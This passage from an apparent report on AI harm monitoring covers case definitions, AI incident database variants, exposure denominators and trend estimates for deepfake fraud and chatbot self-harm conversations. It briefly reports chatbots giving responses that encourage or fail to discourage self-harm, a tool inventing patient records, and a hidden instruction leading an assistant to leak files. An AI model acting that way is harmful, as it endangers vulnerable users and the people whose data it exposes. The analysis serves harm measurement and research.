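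The second premise is only partly true. An employee who always phones back before making a payment is well protected against cloned voices, but that habit doesn't protect her from a fake investment advertisement. A general habit of checking claims with an independent source would transfer better.

If all four premises hold, people with less knowledge and fewer connections should be over-represented among the victims of each new variant, including variants that appear after a fix has ended the previous one. Repeated surveys could test this. If the over-representation disappeared when the variant changed, the theory would be wrong for this harm. Incident records would be a poor test because they are biased toward spectacular cases.

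Even a successful test would not explain why the total amount of harm stays high, because Link and Phelan explain only why some groups suffer more than others. Overall rates of many diseases fell dramatically while the gap between rich and poor persisted. To explain why deepfake fraud as a whole persists, we would have to look at the fraudsters' resources. Fraudsters can reuse contact lists, bank accounts and voice-cloning tools, so blocking one type of scam may just lead them to switch to another. This explanation borrows the theory's reasoning, but the evidence from health research does not directly support it.

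### Mechanisms between structures and events

Conditions such as the availability of cheap tools do not cause fraud by themselves, so a monitoring team needs to know how conditions lead to particular events before it can choose useful indicators. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), the CSET study of AIID reports, identifies six ways this happens. The first two examples in the table come from the study, and the rest are illustrations.

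| Mechanism | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | An app that makes fake nude images |
| AI misuse | A user turns a system to a harmful purpose its developer did not intend | Forum users clone celebrities' voices to say hateful things |
| Attack on an AI system | An attacker makes the system behave harmfully | A hidden instruction makes an assistant leak files |
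| AI failure | The system makes an error, malfunctions or is biased | A note-taking tool invents a patient's drug use |
| Failure of human oversight | People and the system together fail to prevent harm | A lawyer submits invented citations without checking them |
| Integration harm | Using the system in a particular setting has unintended effects | A navigation app sends heavy traffic past a school |

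The mechanism indicates who could prevent the harm. For instance, security against attackers doesn't prevent integration harm, and better testing of a model won't make its users more careful. However, Hoffmann notes that outsiders often can't tell whether someone misused an ordinary model or used one built for harm, so the same kind of fraud could be classified either way.

Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from a non-random set of more than 200 incidents, then checked them against 200 chosen at random. This check makes the list more likely to cover what is in the database. But a count of mechanisms still depends on which incidents are reported. The method also requires a direct link between a system's behaviour and the harm, so the study excludes gradual effects, such as those of AI companions on human relationships.

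Rating each incident by severity does not solve this problem. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to rate AIID incidents on a five-level scale for each of 13 types of harm. According to its description, the scale misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement, because it rates individual incidents.

### Five candidate indicators

The availability and cost of tools can indicate risk, because more people can attempt a harm when the tools for it are cheaper or easier to use. Hoffmann reports that incidents involving pornographic content surged once "nudify" apps became more widely available, although image generators had existed since about 2017. This supports tracking how easily ordinary people can get a tool, rather than when the technology first appeared. The surge was in news reports, so press interest may explain part of it. The indicator could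 also stop tracking risk once tools are nearly free. For example, if fraudsters' main difficulty is getting stolen money out of a bank, cheaper voice cloning will make little difference.

Regulators could use a model's general capability as a substitute for availability, since they can estimate capability from computing power. Hoffmann argues that capability has so far correlated only weakly with harm, and cites many incidents involving simple, single-purpose systems. These incidents show that harm doesn't require a powerful model, but without figures on how much each kind of system is used, we can't tell from them whether powerful models cause more harm per use.

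*Number of actors able to intervene.* A harm should be easier to contain if banks, platforms, developers and police can each stop it at a different point. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues for looking at many such points, including datasets, organisational processes and professional training. But it warns that each organisation may reduce the hazard in its own component without reducing the harm. Failed levees, weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure all contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths in Hurricane Katrina, but the $14.5 billion flood control system built afterwards addressed only the levees. A simple count of actors also includes those who could intervene but never do.

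Measures of governance have the same weakness. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses public information to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. This is a gap in preparation, but a country with good arrangements on paper may not have less harm, and may have more if it created them in response to a serious problem.

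*Dependence on one model.* Suppose 100 hospitals each use a separate model, and each model has an independent 1% chance per year of a serious fault. An average of one hospital is affected per year, with a 63% chance that at least one is. If all 100 use the same model, the average is still one per year, but there is a 99% chance that no hospital is affected and a 1% chance that all of them are affected at once. An incident count would probably stay at zero for decades. Dependence on one model therefore predicts the size of the worst year better than it predicts the average amount of harm.

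Dependence is hard to measure because products with different names may use the same model. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI in critical infrastructure, lists third-party components and "shadow AI" (AI use that nobody approved or documented) among the ways threats can enter a system. A survey of official contracts would miss much of this. When products share a model, its faults can also be fixed centrally.

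When people rely on an AI system without checking its answers, more of its errors should lead to harm. This reliance could be measured by giving users some answers with known errors and counting how many of those answers they accept. That would be a better measure than time spent with a chatbot, because someone may use it all day and check everything. High reliance can still be reasonable if the system makes fewer mistakes than the person would.

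Regional figures on reliance can also be misleading about individuals. Consider two invented regions with 100,000 people each:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users of AI assistants | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Fraud victims among heavy users | 360 (6 per 1,000) | 40 (2 per 1,000) |
| Fraud victims among everyone else | 360 (9 per 1,000) | 240 (3 per 1,000) |
| All fraud victims | 720 (7.2 per 1,000) | 280 (2.8 per 1,000) |

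North has more heavy users and more fraud, but in both regions heavy users are a third less likely to be victims. Perhaps fraudsters target North because its residents are richer. Inferring from group figures alone that heavy users are at greater risk is what epidemiologists call the ecological fallacy. Rose's smoking example shows the opposite danger, that researchers comparing individuals can miss a cause that affects the whole group.

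*Prevalence in population surveys.* Researchers can ask a random sample of people whether they lost money to a deepfake in the past year. This measures harm rather than a condition, but it belongs with the other indicators because it can be used to test whether they predict anything. It also includes victims whose cases never reached the news. The main weaknesses are that people may not know a voice was fake or may be too embarrassed to report the loss, and that rare harms require large samples. If 10 people in a survey of 2,000 report a loss, the estimated rate is 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 0.9%. A rise to 15 victims the next year could easily be due to chance.

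### Showing that an indicator predicts harm

Over a few years, many AI-related quantities will rise together, including the number of tools, users and news stories. A correlation between two of them is therefore weak evidence that one causes the other. A better test would use places where the condition changed at different times. If several countries restricted nudify apps in different years, researchers could predict that fake images of pupils would become less common in each country after its restriction, then check this with school surveys. They should not measure the outcome with incident reports, because a new law would probably also draw press coverage, which could increase the number of reports.

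This kind of test is harder when a theory concerns society as a whole. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that AI could cause an existential catastrophe through many smaller disruptions. These would gradually weaken economic, political and military systems until a further shock led to irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the more familiar sudden catastrophe caused by a superintelligent system. She illustrates her hypothesis mainly with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, unemployment and other harms reinforce one another.

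The hypothesis gives a good reason to monitor harms that seem tolerable one at a time. However, it involves critical thresholds whose values Kasirzadeh leaves for other work, and she allows for temporary recoveries. So neither a fall in incidents nor many years without a collapse would count against it. To test it, someone would have to specify which system is weakening and how to tell. For example, if AI disruptions are weakening payment systems, banks should take longer to recover from similar failures as the disruptions accumulate. Steady or falling recovery times would be evidence against this part of the hypothesis.

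*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) raises a similar difficulty. It argues that AI companies can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure, because the organisational dynamics that cause drift operate through those same processes. This may be true, but if so, passing safety checks can't show that a company isn't drifting. The paper bases its account on three technological disasters, but the pattern they share might be just as common among organisations that never had one. The theory therefore also needs to identify something that distinguishes a drifting company from a safe one before a disaster. One candidate is the number of times managers relaxed a safety limit after a test exceeded it.

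*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) divides structural risks into those that begin with existing social structures, those that begin with AI systems, and harmful feedback loops. Kasirzadeh describes a possible loop in which governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. To anticipate such dynamics, Kilian proposes mapping scenarios, running simulations and exploring possible futures. These methods can suggest conditions that nobody has thought to measure, but they can't show how common a condition is now. A simulation's results also depend on its designers' assumptions.

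### What each measure should decide

| Measure | Decisions it can support |
|---|---|
| Incident reports | Whether a fix has failed somewhere, and which variant to investigate |
| Classification by mechanism | Whether the developer, the deployer or the user is best placed to act |
| Surveys and complete official records | How much harm there is, and whether a policy has reduced it |
| Structural indicators | Where to prepare before harm occurs, and which shared dependencies to reduce |
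| Scenarios and simulations | Which conditions to start measuring |

The appropriate response also depends on how the harm develops. The World Internet Conference recommends prompt containment for harms that are frequent and spread quickly, and sustained monitoring with early adjustment for harms that accumulate. It recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment when the consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse. Incident reports are most useful for containment, while structural indicators are most useful for slower or rarer harms, where it may be too late to act by the time there are enough incidents to count.

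An unvalidated indicator can justify cheap precautions, such as a backup system for hospitals that share a model, but it is a poor basis for punishing a company or announcing that a harm has doubled. When indicators and surveys conflict, the team should find out why. If voice cloning gets cheaper for several years but surveys show no increase in fraud, banks may have become better at stopping payments, in which case the team should track that too. If it finds no such explanation, it should stop using the price of voice cloning to predict fraud.

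## How do you define a case when the form keeps changing?

Researchers need a rule for what counts as a deepfake fraud before they can count cases in a survey or database. A rule tied too closely to the harm's current form will miss later forms, while one that is too loose will include unrelated events. Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem, including for diseases whose cause nobody yet knew.

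### Case definitions in public health

A case definition, the rule for what counts as a case, makes counts comparable. According to CDC's *Lesson 1*, if everyone uses the same definition, a difference between two places or two years probably reflects a real difference in illness rather than in how officials classified it.

Many case definitions sort cases into tiers by strength of evidence. Under the US measles definition of 1996, any fever with a rash was a suspected case. A probable case had the full set of symptoms, including a rash lasting at least three days, but no informative laboratory result and no known link to a confirmed case. Officials confirmed a case if a laboratory found evidence of measles, or if a patient with the full symptoms had a link to a confirmed case. They could reclassify cases as results arrived. In a large outbreak, some cases may stay suspected or probable permanently,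 because testing everyone would be wasteful.

Tiers for deepfake fraud might look like this:

| Tier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Suspected | Someone lost money after a real person seemed to ask for it or vouch for it, and that person denies involvement |
| Probable | As above, and an automated detector labels a surviving recording as AI-generated |
| Confirmed | As for suspected, and either a forensic examination shows that the recording is AI-generated or it matches one from a confirmed case |

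A detector's result is not enough to put a case in the top tier. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) warns editors that such a result may not justify stating as fact that AI produced the material. A monitoring team should publish the tiers separately, because a new variant will probably appear first as suspected cases, before anyone knows how to confirm it.

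Some diseases have no distinctive laboratory result. Kawasaki syndrome is a childhood illness with no known cause, so doctors identify it by a fever of at least five days, four of five listed signs, and the lack of a more reasonable explanation. Listeriosis, by contrast, can appear as meningitis, stillbirth or several other conditions, but a laboratory must find one particular bacterium to confirm a case.

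Syndromic surveillance tracks illness quickly by using data on symptoms, such as the complaints that patients report at emergency departments. *Syndromic Surveillance Data*, from the US Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, notes that these data are often available within 24 hours of a visit, usually before a laboratory test or final diagnosis. A bank could do something similar by counting customers who report that someone impersonated a relative or public figure to get money from them, without waiting to find out whether AI was involved. The count would include impersonations that didn't involve AI, but it wouldn't depend on anyone recognising the latest tool.

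A definition made for counting cases should not be used to decide what happens to an individual. The CDC warns against using its surveillance definitions as the only basis for a diagnosis, since a doctor may have good evidence of a disease in a patient who doesn't meet them. Likewise, a bank shouldn't refuse a refund just because a customer's loss falls outside a monitoring team's definition.

### Effect, mechanism or system

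An AI harm can be defined by what happens to the victim, by how it happens, or by which system is involved. The table shows whether a case of deepfake fraud still counts under each definition after three kinds of change.

| A case is a fraud in which... | New version of the product | Rival's product | New technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect: someone loses money because AI-generated media imitated a person they trust | Counts | Counts | Counts |
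| Mechanism: a cloned voice on a phone call persuades someone to pay | Counts | Counts | Drops out |
| System: the fraudster used one named voice generator | Unclear | Drops out | Counts |

Only the definition by effect still works after all three changes. But it requires AI-generated media, so if fraudsters went back to human impersonators, the count would fall even though no fewer people were losing money. It also helps little in choosing a fix, so a team should also record the mechanism and system for each case where it knows them.

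Defining a harm by its cause works better when every case has the same cause and people can test for it, as with listeriosis. The ChatGPT data leak fit this description because engineers could check whether a program used the faulty version of redis-py. A definition based on the effect, such as "a user sees another user's data", would have grouped that leak with leaks that had other causes.

### Testing the AIID variant definition

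In 2022, McGregor and colleagues defined an AIID variant as an incident that shares the same causative factors as a known incident, produces similar harms and involves the same intelligent systems. The October 2026 guide requires only that the causes be "substantially similar", but the system must still be the same.

Suppose a lawyer files a brief containing court cases that a chatbot invented. Months later, another lawyer does the same, using the same chatbot after its maker has replaced the underlying model. The second filing is a variant of the first if "the same system" means the product, but not if it means the model. The definition doesn't specify which meaning applies, although Atherton and McGregor caution researchers against assuming that a system named in 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026.

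If the other lawyer used a rival company's chatbot, the filing is not a variant, however similar the brief. If the original chatbot uses a new technique, such as searching a legal database, and now misquotes real cases instead of inventing them, an editor would have to judge whether the causes are similar enough. When the mechanism differs substantially, or when the system in either event is unknown, the guide generally recommends a looser "related incident" link. Much deepfake fraud therefore doesn't count as a variant, because investigators often can't identify the tool.

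Editors may also lack the information that the test requires. Agarwal and Nene's *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) found that neither AIID nor the AIAAIC repository had a field for the version of an application or the cause of an incident. AIID now has a field for the systems involved, but editors don't have to research it for older incidents. Paeth and colleagues point out that self-driving cars can crash for different reasons, such as braking unexpectedly on a highway or misreading a stop sign, and that reports often lack the technical details needed to tell these reasons apart.

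A count of AIID variants would therefore make a poor time series. Suppose courts find 20 briefs that cite fake cases every quarter, all written with one chatbot. If half of the lawyers filing such briefs switch to a rival's chatbot, the number of new variants falls to 10 a quarter. If the first company then replaces its model and editors treat the new one as a different system, the number falls to zero, even though courts still find 20 such briefs a quarter. Adding the related incidents would not reliably fix the series, because editors can link incidents that share only an actor or a lawsuit.

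However, McGregor and colleagues introduced variants for other purposes, one of which was to save labour. If a facial-recognition system at a checkpoint keeps misidentifying people, editors could not investigate each error as a new incident, but they could file each under the first incident and give it its own number. Another purpose, given when they announced the change, was to collect large sets of inputs that had led to harm, for use in safety testing. The same-system requirement helps here, since developers testing a repair need examples that made their own system fail.

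### Writing a monitoring question

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* proposes a scheme called SORT for defining what to count before counting starts. SORT stands for subject (who or what is at risk), opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), risk event (the harm to be counted), and timeframe (the period). Together they form the question "Among (subject) that (opportunity), how many (risk event) per (timeframe)?"

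One of the paper's examples asks how many US residents exposed to online investment scams involving deepfakes lose money per calendar year. This would leave out a cloned voice asking for a ransom. A question about the wider class could be:

> Among adults living in the United Kingdom (subject) who receive a request for money or an investment offer in which AI-generated audio, images or video imitate a real person (opportunity), how many lose money as a result (risk event) each calendar year (timeframe)?

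This question doesn't depend on a particular model, platform or script, so it covers telephone calls, video meetings and advertisements. Writing it out also exposes choices that a vaguer label would hide. The question counts people, so someone defrauded twice in a year counts once. It would leave out a case like Arup's, where the company lost the money, so companies need a separate question.

The question above also leaves out failed attempts. AIID would count a transfer that a bank employee stopped at the last moment as a near harm. If banks became better at stopping payments, the answer would fall. That would correctly reflect fewer losses, but fraudsters might be trying as often as before. A second question could count attempts by keeping the same subject and opportunity and using "try to send money" as the risk event.

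### What partial matches reveal

A question can also be too narrow. The SORT paper gives the example of teenagers who die by suicide with help from a language model. A search would find few full matches but many partial ones, such as adults who died in similar circumstances and people who survived an attempt. The paper suggests that a question may be overspecified when partial matches greatly outnumber full ones. If the ratio of partial to full matches rises over time, the harm may be moving outside the definition.

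The paper uses "partial match" in two ways. In the main text, it is an incident that meets some parts of the question and not others. In the accompanying software, it is one for which a language model could not determine whether the subject or the risk event fits. If the question is about teenagers, an adult's death is a partial match only in the first sense, because the model can determine that an adult isn't a teenager.

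The remedy depends on which kind of partial match is common. Suppose a search finds 5 full matches and 60 partial ones. If most of the 60 involve adults, the analyst could widen the question, but if most involve people whose age is missing, the analyst needs better records. Missing information is a likely explanation with this software, because by default the model reads only an incident's title, description and list of parties, and it is told to answer "indeterminate" when in doubt. So the analyst should read some of the partial matches before rewriting the question.

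The software also judges only the subject and the risk event. For a question about people who seek support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts, it found 12 full matches in AIID for 2025. Three were reports of safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful answers. The testers were presumably not seeking support, so these reports arguably fail the opportunity part of the question.

### Why rare harms are hard to classify

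The researchers compared the judgements of the software, running Claude 3.5 Haiku, with those of three or four people on each of two questions. For injuries involving self-driving cars, the average agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.69 between the model and a person, and 0.56 between two people. For chatbots and self-harm, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. The researchers treat this as a sanity check because there were so few raters and only one run.

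The test sample was chosen to include full matches, partial matches and non-matches, so cases were probably much more common in it than in ordinary records. A classifier that does well on such a sample can still do badly on records where cases are rare.

Suppose a team searches 100,000 records, of which 0.2% are real cases. Its classifier flags 90% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and leaves out 99% of the other records (its specificity).

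| | Real cases | Other records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 998 | 1,178 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,802 | 98,822 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,178 flags, or about 15%, are correct. The classifier rarely flags a record that isn't a real case, but there are so many of these records that false alarms outnumber real cases. If 20% of the records were real cases, about 96% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

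This also affects trends. If the number of real cases doubled to 400, flags would rise by only 15%, from 1,178 to 1,356. But if an update to the classifier lowered its specificity from 99% to 98.5%, flags would rise by 42% without any change in the harm.

In principle, the team can correct for these errors:

real cases = (flags − false-positive rate × records) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

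With a false-positive rate of 1%, this gives (1,178 − 1,000)/0.89 = 200, the right answer. If the team mistakenly believed the rate was 1.1%, it would get about 88. The SORT paper reports a similar warning from OpenAI that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers for rare events. OpenAI was discussing its estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

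A safer method is to treat the flags as suspected cases and have people check them. A team can feasibly read 1,178 records, but usually not 100,000. However, checking the flags doesn't recover the 20 missed cases, and a random sample of 1,000 unflagged records would contain only 0.2 of them on average. The team might therefore not notice if the classifier started missing more cases, which is likely when the harm takes a form that the classifier's designers had not seen.

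### Changing the definition without breaking the series

Even a good definition may need revision. CDC published its first definition of SARS in March 2003, before the cause was known. It relied on symptoms and either travel to an affected area or contact with a possible case. After scientists identified a new coronavirus, CDC added laboratory criteria. The definition had changed several more times by June, and a much more complex version followed in December.

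When a definition changes, new counts are not comparable with old ones. In the invented example below, version 1 of the deepfake fraud definition covers calls and video meetings, and version 2 adds advertisements. The team has applied both versions to both years.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 200 | 150 | −25% |
| Version 2 | 260 | 330 | +27% |

If the team had switched versions at the start of 2026, it would have reported a 65% rise, from 200 to 330. Running both versions side by side shows that the older forms declined while the class as a whole grew.

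To reclassify old records, the team needs the original descriptions, including those of events it rejected at the time. If it no longer has them, scaling up the old figures is not a reliable substitute, because it assumes that the mix of variants stayed the same, which is unlikely for a harm that keeps changing form. In 2026, the team counted 2.2 times as many cases under version 2 as under version 1. Applying that ratio to 2025 would give 440 cases instead of 260, which is too high because advertisements were a smaller part of the problem that year.

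AIID has begun to number and date its guide. Under the October 2026 version, the new rules apply by default to new incidents and those under active revision, while broad changes to old records should have a defined scope and leave a recoverable record. This is sensible for a working archive, but for now the database will contain records made under different rules. Atherton and McGregor also warn that merging duplicate names for companies or other entities can change their incident counts without any new incident. Researchers should therefore report the version and download date they used. If a language model classifies incidents, its exact version and instructions are also part of the definition. The SORT software records the model's name for each run.

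### How broad should the class be?

How broad a case definition should be depends partly on its purpose. The US definition of a suspected rubella case was any generalised rash that came on suddenly, which would also include rashes from measles, chickenpox and drug allergies. Health officials accept such false alarms for rare and dangerous diseases like plague, where they need to find every case. Investigators looking for the source of a *Salmonella* outbreak do better with confirmed infections only, because diarrhoea has many other causes. Similarly, a team needs a broad definition to find new forms of an AI harm and a strict one to establish what caused a particular group of cases.

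A class that is too broad can hide opposite trends. "Harm from chatbots" would combine invented court cases with encouragement of self-harm, so a fall in one could cancel out a rise in the other. For deliberate harms, a useful test is whether people would switch to the second form if a fix blocked the first. Fraudsters might well switch from cloned voices to fake advertisements, so those two belong in one class. For accidental harms, a better test is whether the same precaution would prevent both forms. Checking sources would catch invented citations in both a court filing and a health report, but it wouldn't protect someone whom a chatbot encourages to self-harm.

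When it is unclear whether variants are related, the team can count the broader class and label each case with its variant. It can split the class later if the variants turn out to be unrelated, but it may not be able to recover cases it never recorded.

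## How can you tell whether such a harm is growing?

Total harm can rise while each use of a system becomes safer, as in the driverless taxi example. Even a team with a good case definition therefore needs to estimate exposure to tell whether a system has become more dangerous or people are just using it more.

Estimating whether a harm is growing is easier than estimating how common it is. A database that misses nearly all cases can still show the right trend if it misses the same share every year.

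### Finding a denominator

Self-driving cars are the easiest case, because companies can count miles. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* takes its crash figures from reports that companies must file with the US road-safety regulator. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Miles driven rose faster, from about 57 million to about 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to about 5.4 crashes per million miles.

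These mileage figures are partly guesswork. The industry's published totals stop in May 2025, so the researchers scaled up from Waymo's announcements. They took Waymo's share of the industry to be the average of two estimates, 49% and 68%. Using only one of those estimates would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4 or 7.5, both below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion holds.

Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that nobody has a comparable figure for most other AI harms. He advises a project that needs such figures to classify AI harms by phase. Exposure to deepfakes could mean the number of fake files people make, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which one could do damage, and there is no registry of any of these. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but the useful figure would be the number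 of hiring decisions that AI influences, which employers don't have to disclose.

The choice of denominator can make a harm appear to grow or shrink when it hasn't changed. Santoro notes that a hospital could count every output of an AI system, every decision in which a clinician responds to an output, or every patient visit in which AI is active. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI contributes to 20 injuries a year across 50,000 visits and produces 40 outputs per visit, which gives 10 injuries per million outputs. If an update doubles the number of outputs, most of which nobody reads, that rate halves to 5 per million, but patients are no safer and the rate per visit stays at 4 per 10,000.

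### Four tiers of evidence

In the classification framework, an analyst first defines the question with the SORT scheme, then estimates harm and exposure in each of two periods. The framework has four tiers of evidence for these estimates.

| Tier | Source of the estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One authoritative source measures the quantity directly | Mandatory crash reports |
| 2 | The analyst combines several partial sources | Census data and a survey of how often people meet scams |
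| 3 | Experts give a plausible range | Wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, if experts can supply one |
| 4 | Nobody can give a useful estimate, so the analyst abstains | AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms |

The analyst abstains if the experts cannot agree, or if the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom. The researchers call this "principled abstention" and treat it as a finding, because it shows regulators which data to collect and keeps people from mistaking missing data for an absence of harm. Confidence in the whole result is only as high as confidence in its weakest estimate, so excellent crash data cannot make up for a poor estimate of miles driven.

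If the estimates are good enough, the two trends place the harm on one of four trajectories.

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

An escalating harm calls for an urgent response. A mitigating one suggests that safeguards are working, though they could still fail. When a harm is concentrating, fewer people are exposed but they fare worse, so measures aimed at that group make more sense than general ones. A receding harm may need nothing new. These names don't indicate how much harm there is. Self-driving crashes, for example, count as "mitigating" even though their number nearly doubled.

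### Working through the self-harm case

The framework's main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is how often the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. Nobody publishes a direct measurement, so the researchers combined partial sources:

1. They estimated how many people use chatbots. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, of whom about 18% were in the US. Allowing for ChatGPT's share of web traffic, they put weekly US users of all chatbots at 34 million and 243 million on those dates.
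2. They estimated exposure. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbots, this gives about 51,000 people a week at the start and 365,000 at the end. Over each full year, the researchers estimated 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
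3. They assumed how often the chatbot responded badly, based on OpenAI's tests of successive models. The assumed share was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
4. They multiplied the monthly conversations by these shares and added up the results.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
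| Harm rate | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

Exposure rose and the harm rate fell, so the trajectory is mitigating, even though total harm increased. "Harm" here means a bad response, so the estimate doesn't measure how many people were injured.

The 2024 rate of 0.60 is an assumption rather than a finding. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying conversations by 60%, so dividing by the same number of conversations gives 60% again. The 0.33 is likewise an average of the three assumed shares, weighted by how much people used chatbots in each part of 2025.

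Annual totals also don't show what happened within 2025. On the same assumptions, about 31,000 people a week had a conversation with a bad response in January 2024. Interpolating between the published user figures gives roughly 150,000 a week in July 2025, but the number fell to about 29,000 by December. Total harm therefore ended slightly below its starting level, although exposure had grown sevenfold. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and reversal within a period, so a team with monthly estimates should publish them.

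### What the percentages mean

The researchers gave each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and double the estimate. They used 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, then drew random values for all four quantities many times. They classified 58.6% of the draws as mitigating, 31.6% as unclassifiable and 9.8% as escalating.

Repeating the calculation from the published inputs gives a falling rate in about 82% of draws, a rising rate in about 14% and a flat rate in only 4%. The researchers subtract the rising share from the falling share and count only the difference, about 69%, as classifiable. Most of the remaining draws, nearly a third of the total, therefore do show a rise or a fall. This is a deliberately cautious way to present evidence in which a fall is about six times as likely as a rise.

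A bigger problem is that the simulation draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated harm from exposure. If they overestimated the number of users, both figures would be too high and the error would cancel out of the rate. The most important uncertainty is in the assumed shares of bad responses. The factor of 2 used for it is only a rough judgment, so the decimal place in 58.6% means very little.

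The simulation is also poorly suited to harms with steady exposure. The basic grid classifies a harm as escalating if its rate rises while exposure stays flat, but the simulation labels every draw with flat exposure "unclassifiable", even if harm doubled. For an endemic harm in a mature product, an analyst should look at the trend in the harm rate directly.

### How much rests on one company's figures?

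If the true share were 0.30% rather than 0.15% in both years, harm and exposure would both double and the trajectory would stay the same. But the 0.15% estimate dates from October 2025 and was applied to conversations from as early as January 2024, when people may have been less inclined to confide in chatbots. If they were, exposure more than tripled.

The assumed shares of bad responses are less well supported. OpenAI's automated tests scored the October model as 91% compliant with the behaviour it wanted and the previous GPT-5 as 77% compliant, close to the 92% and 80% that the researchers used. But OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It also counted as bad any response that did not fully comply, a broader category than responses that fail to discourage self-harm.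 The estimate of 4 million is therefore probably too high, perhaps by a lot. If real conversations went wrong a tenth as often as assumed throughout, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, but the trend would be the same.

The direction of the trend is more robust. The assumed shares imply that bad responses became 87% less common between the oldest model and the newest. Clinicians who judged the responses found a reduction of only 52% compared with GPT-4o. Applying that smaller improvement from August onward gives a 2025 rate of about 0.43, still well below 0.60. The rate is also about 0.43 if ChatGPT improved as assumed while every rival stayed at 60%.

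The conclusion would be wrong if the improvement in tests did not carry over to real conversations. OpenAI estimates that non-compliant responses to self-harm fell by 65% in actual use as it introduced the new model and other safeguards. This evidence is relevant but comes from the same company, which also says future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

Incident databases do not provide an independent check. The assessed harm count in AIID rose from 2 in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025, which the researchers describe as consistent with their trend. But two entries account for nearly all of the increase, and one of them reports OpenAI's own statement about suicidal users. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories from the OECD's monitor, its count was 1 in 2024 and 4 in 2025.

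The series would be hard to extend to 2026. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it doesn't give the rates before and after. A rise from 40% to 60% safe and a rise from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements, but the first removes a third of the failures and the second removes three-quarters. OpenAI also describes risks that become apparent only across several conversations, which a count of single conversations would miss.

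### Why deliberate harms defeat the method

The researchers could not classify either AI-enabled cyberattacks or deepfake investment scams using the same method. For cyberattacks, they used data from the telecoms company Verizon. In one year, confirmed breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most breaches in the sector involved firms of unknown size, so the fall among large firms may only reflect which cases reached Verizon. No source separated attacks that used AI from those that did not.

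FBI complaint figures don't show whether deepfake scams are growing. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the FBI's earlier reports had no section on AI, so there is no earlier figure to compare. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or consumer organisation.

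The main obstacle is measuring exposure. A driver's miles can be counted whether or not there is a crash, but fraudsters don't report their attempts, and people who ignore a fake advertisement rarely report it. If losses rise by half while attempts triple, each attempt has become half as likely to succeed. If attempts rise by only a fifth, each has become 25% more likely to succeed. The researchers suspect that attempts at deepfake fraud are rising faster than losses, which would make the trajectory mitigating, but they rightly decline to classify it on a guess.

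Dividing the number of victims by everyone a fraudster might reach instead, such as the 249 million American adults who use the internet, would not show whether people were getting better at spotting scams. The number of internet users barely changes from year to year, so the rate would follow the count of victims. The researchers consider their classification of voice-clone fraud weak for this reason.

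Some unintended harms also lack usable data. The researchers had to abstain on wrongful arrests due to facial recognition because only a few cases a year are known and nobody keeps a full record of the searches that state and local police run.

### Six phases and how to assign them

Abraham and colleagues use a monthly series and assign the harm to one of six phases, much as health agencies classified the stages of the COVID-19 pandemic when case counts were unreliable. Comparing two years is a cruder way to follow a harm that changes continually.

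| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and the rate is very low |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents increase faster than use of the system |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate stays high and safeguards have made little difference |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but safeguards hold down their rate and severity |
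| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work |

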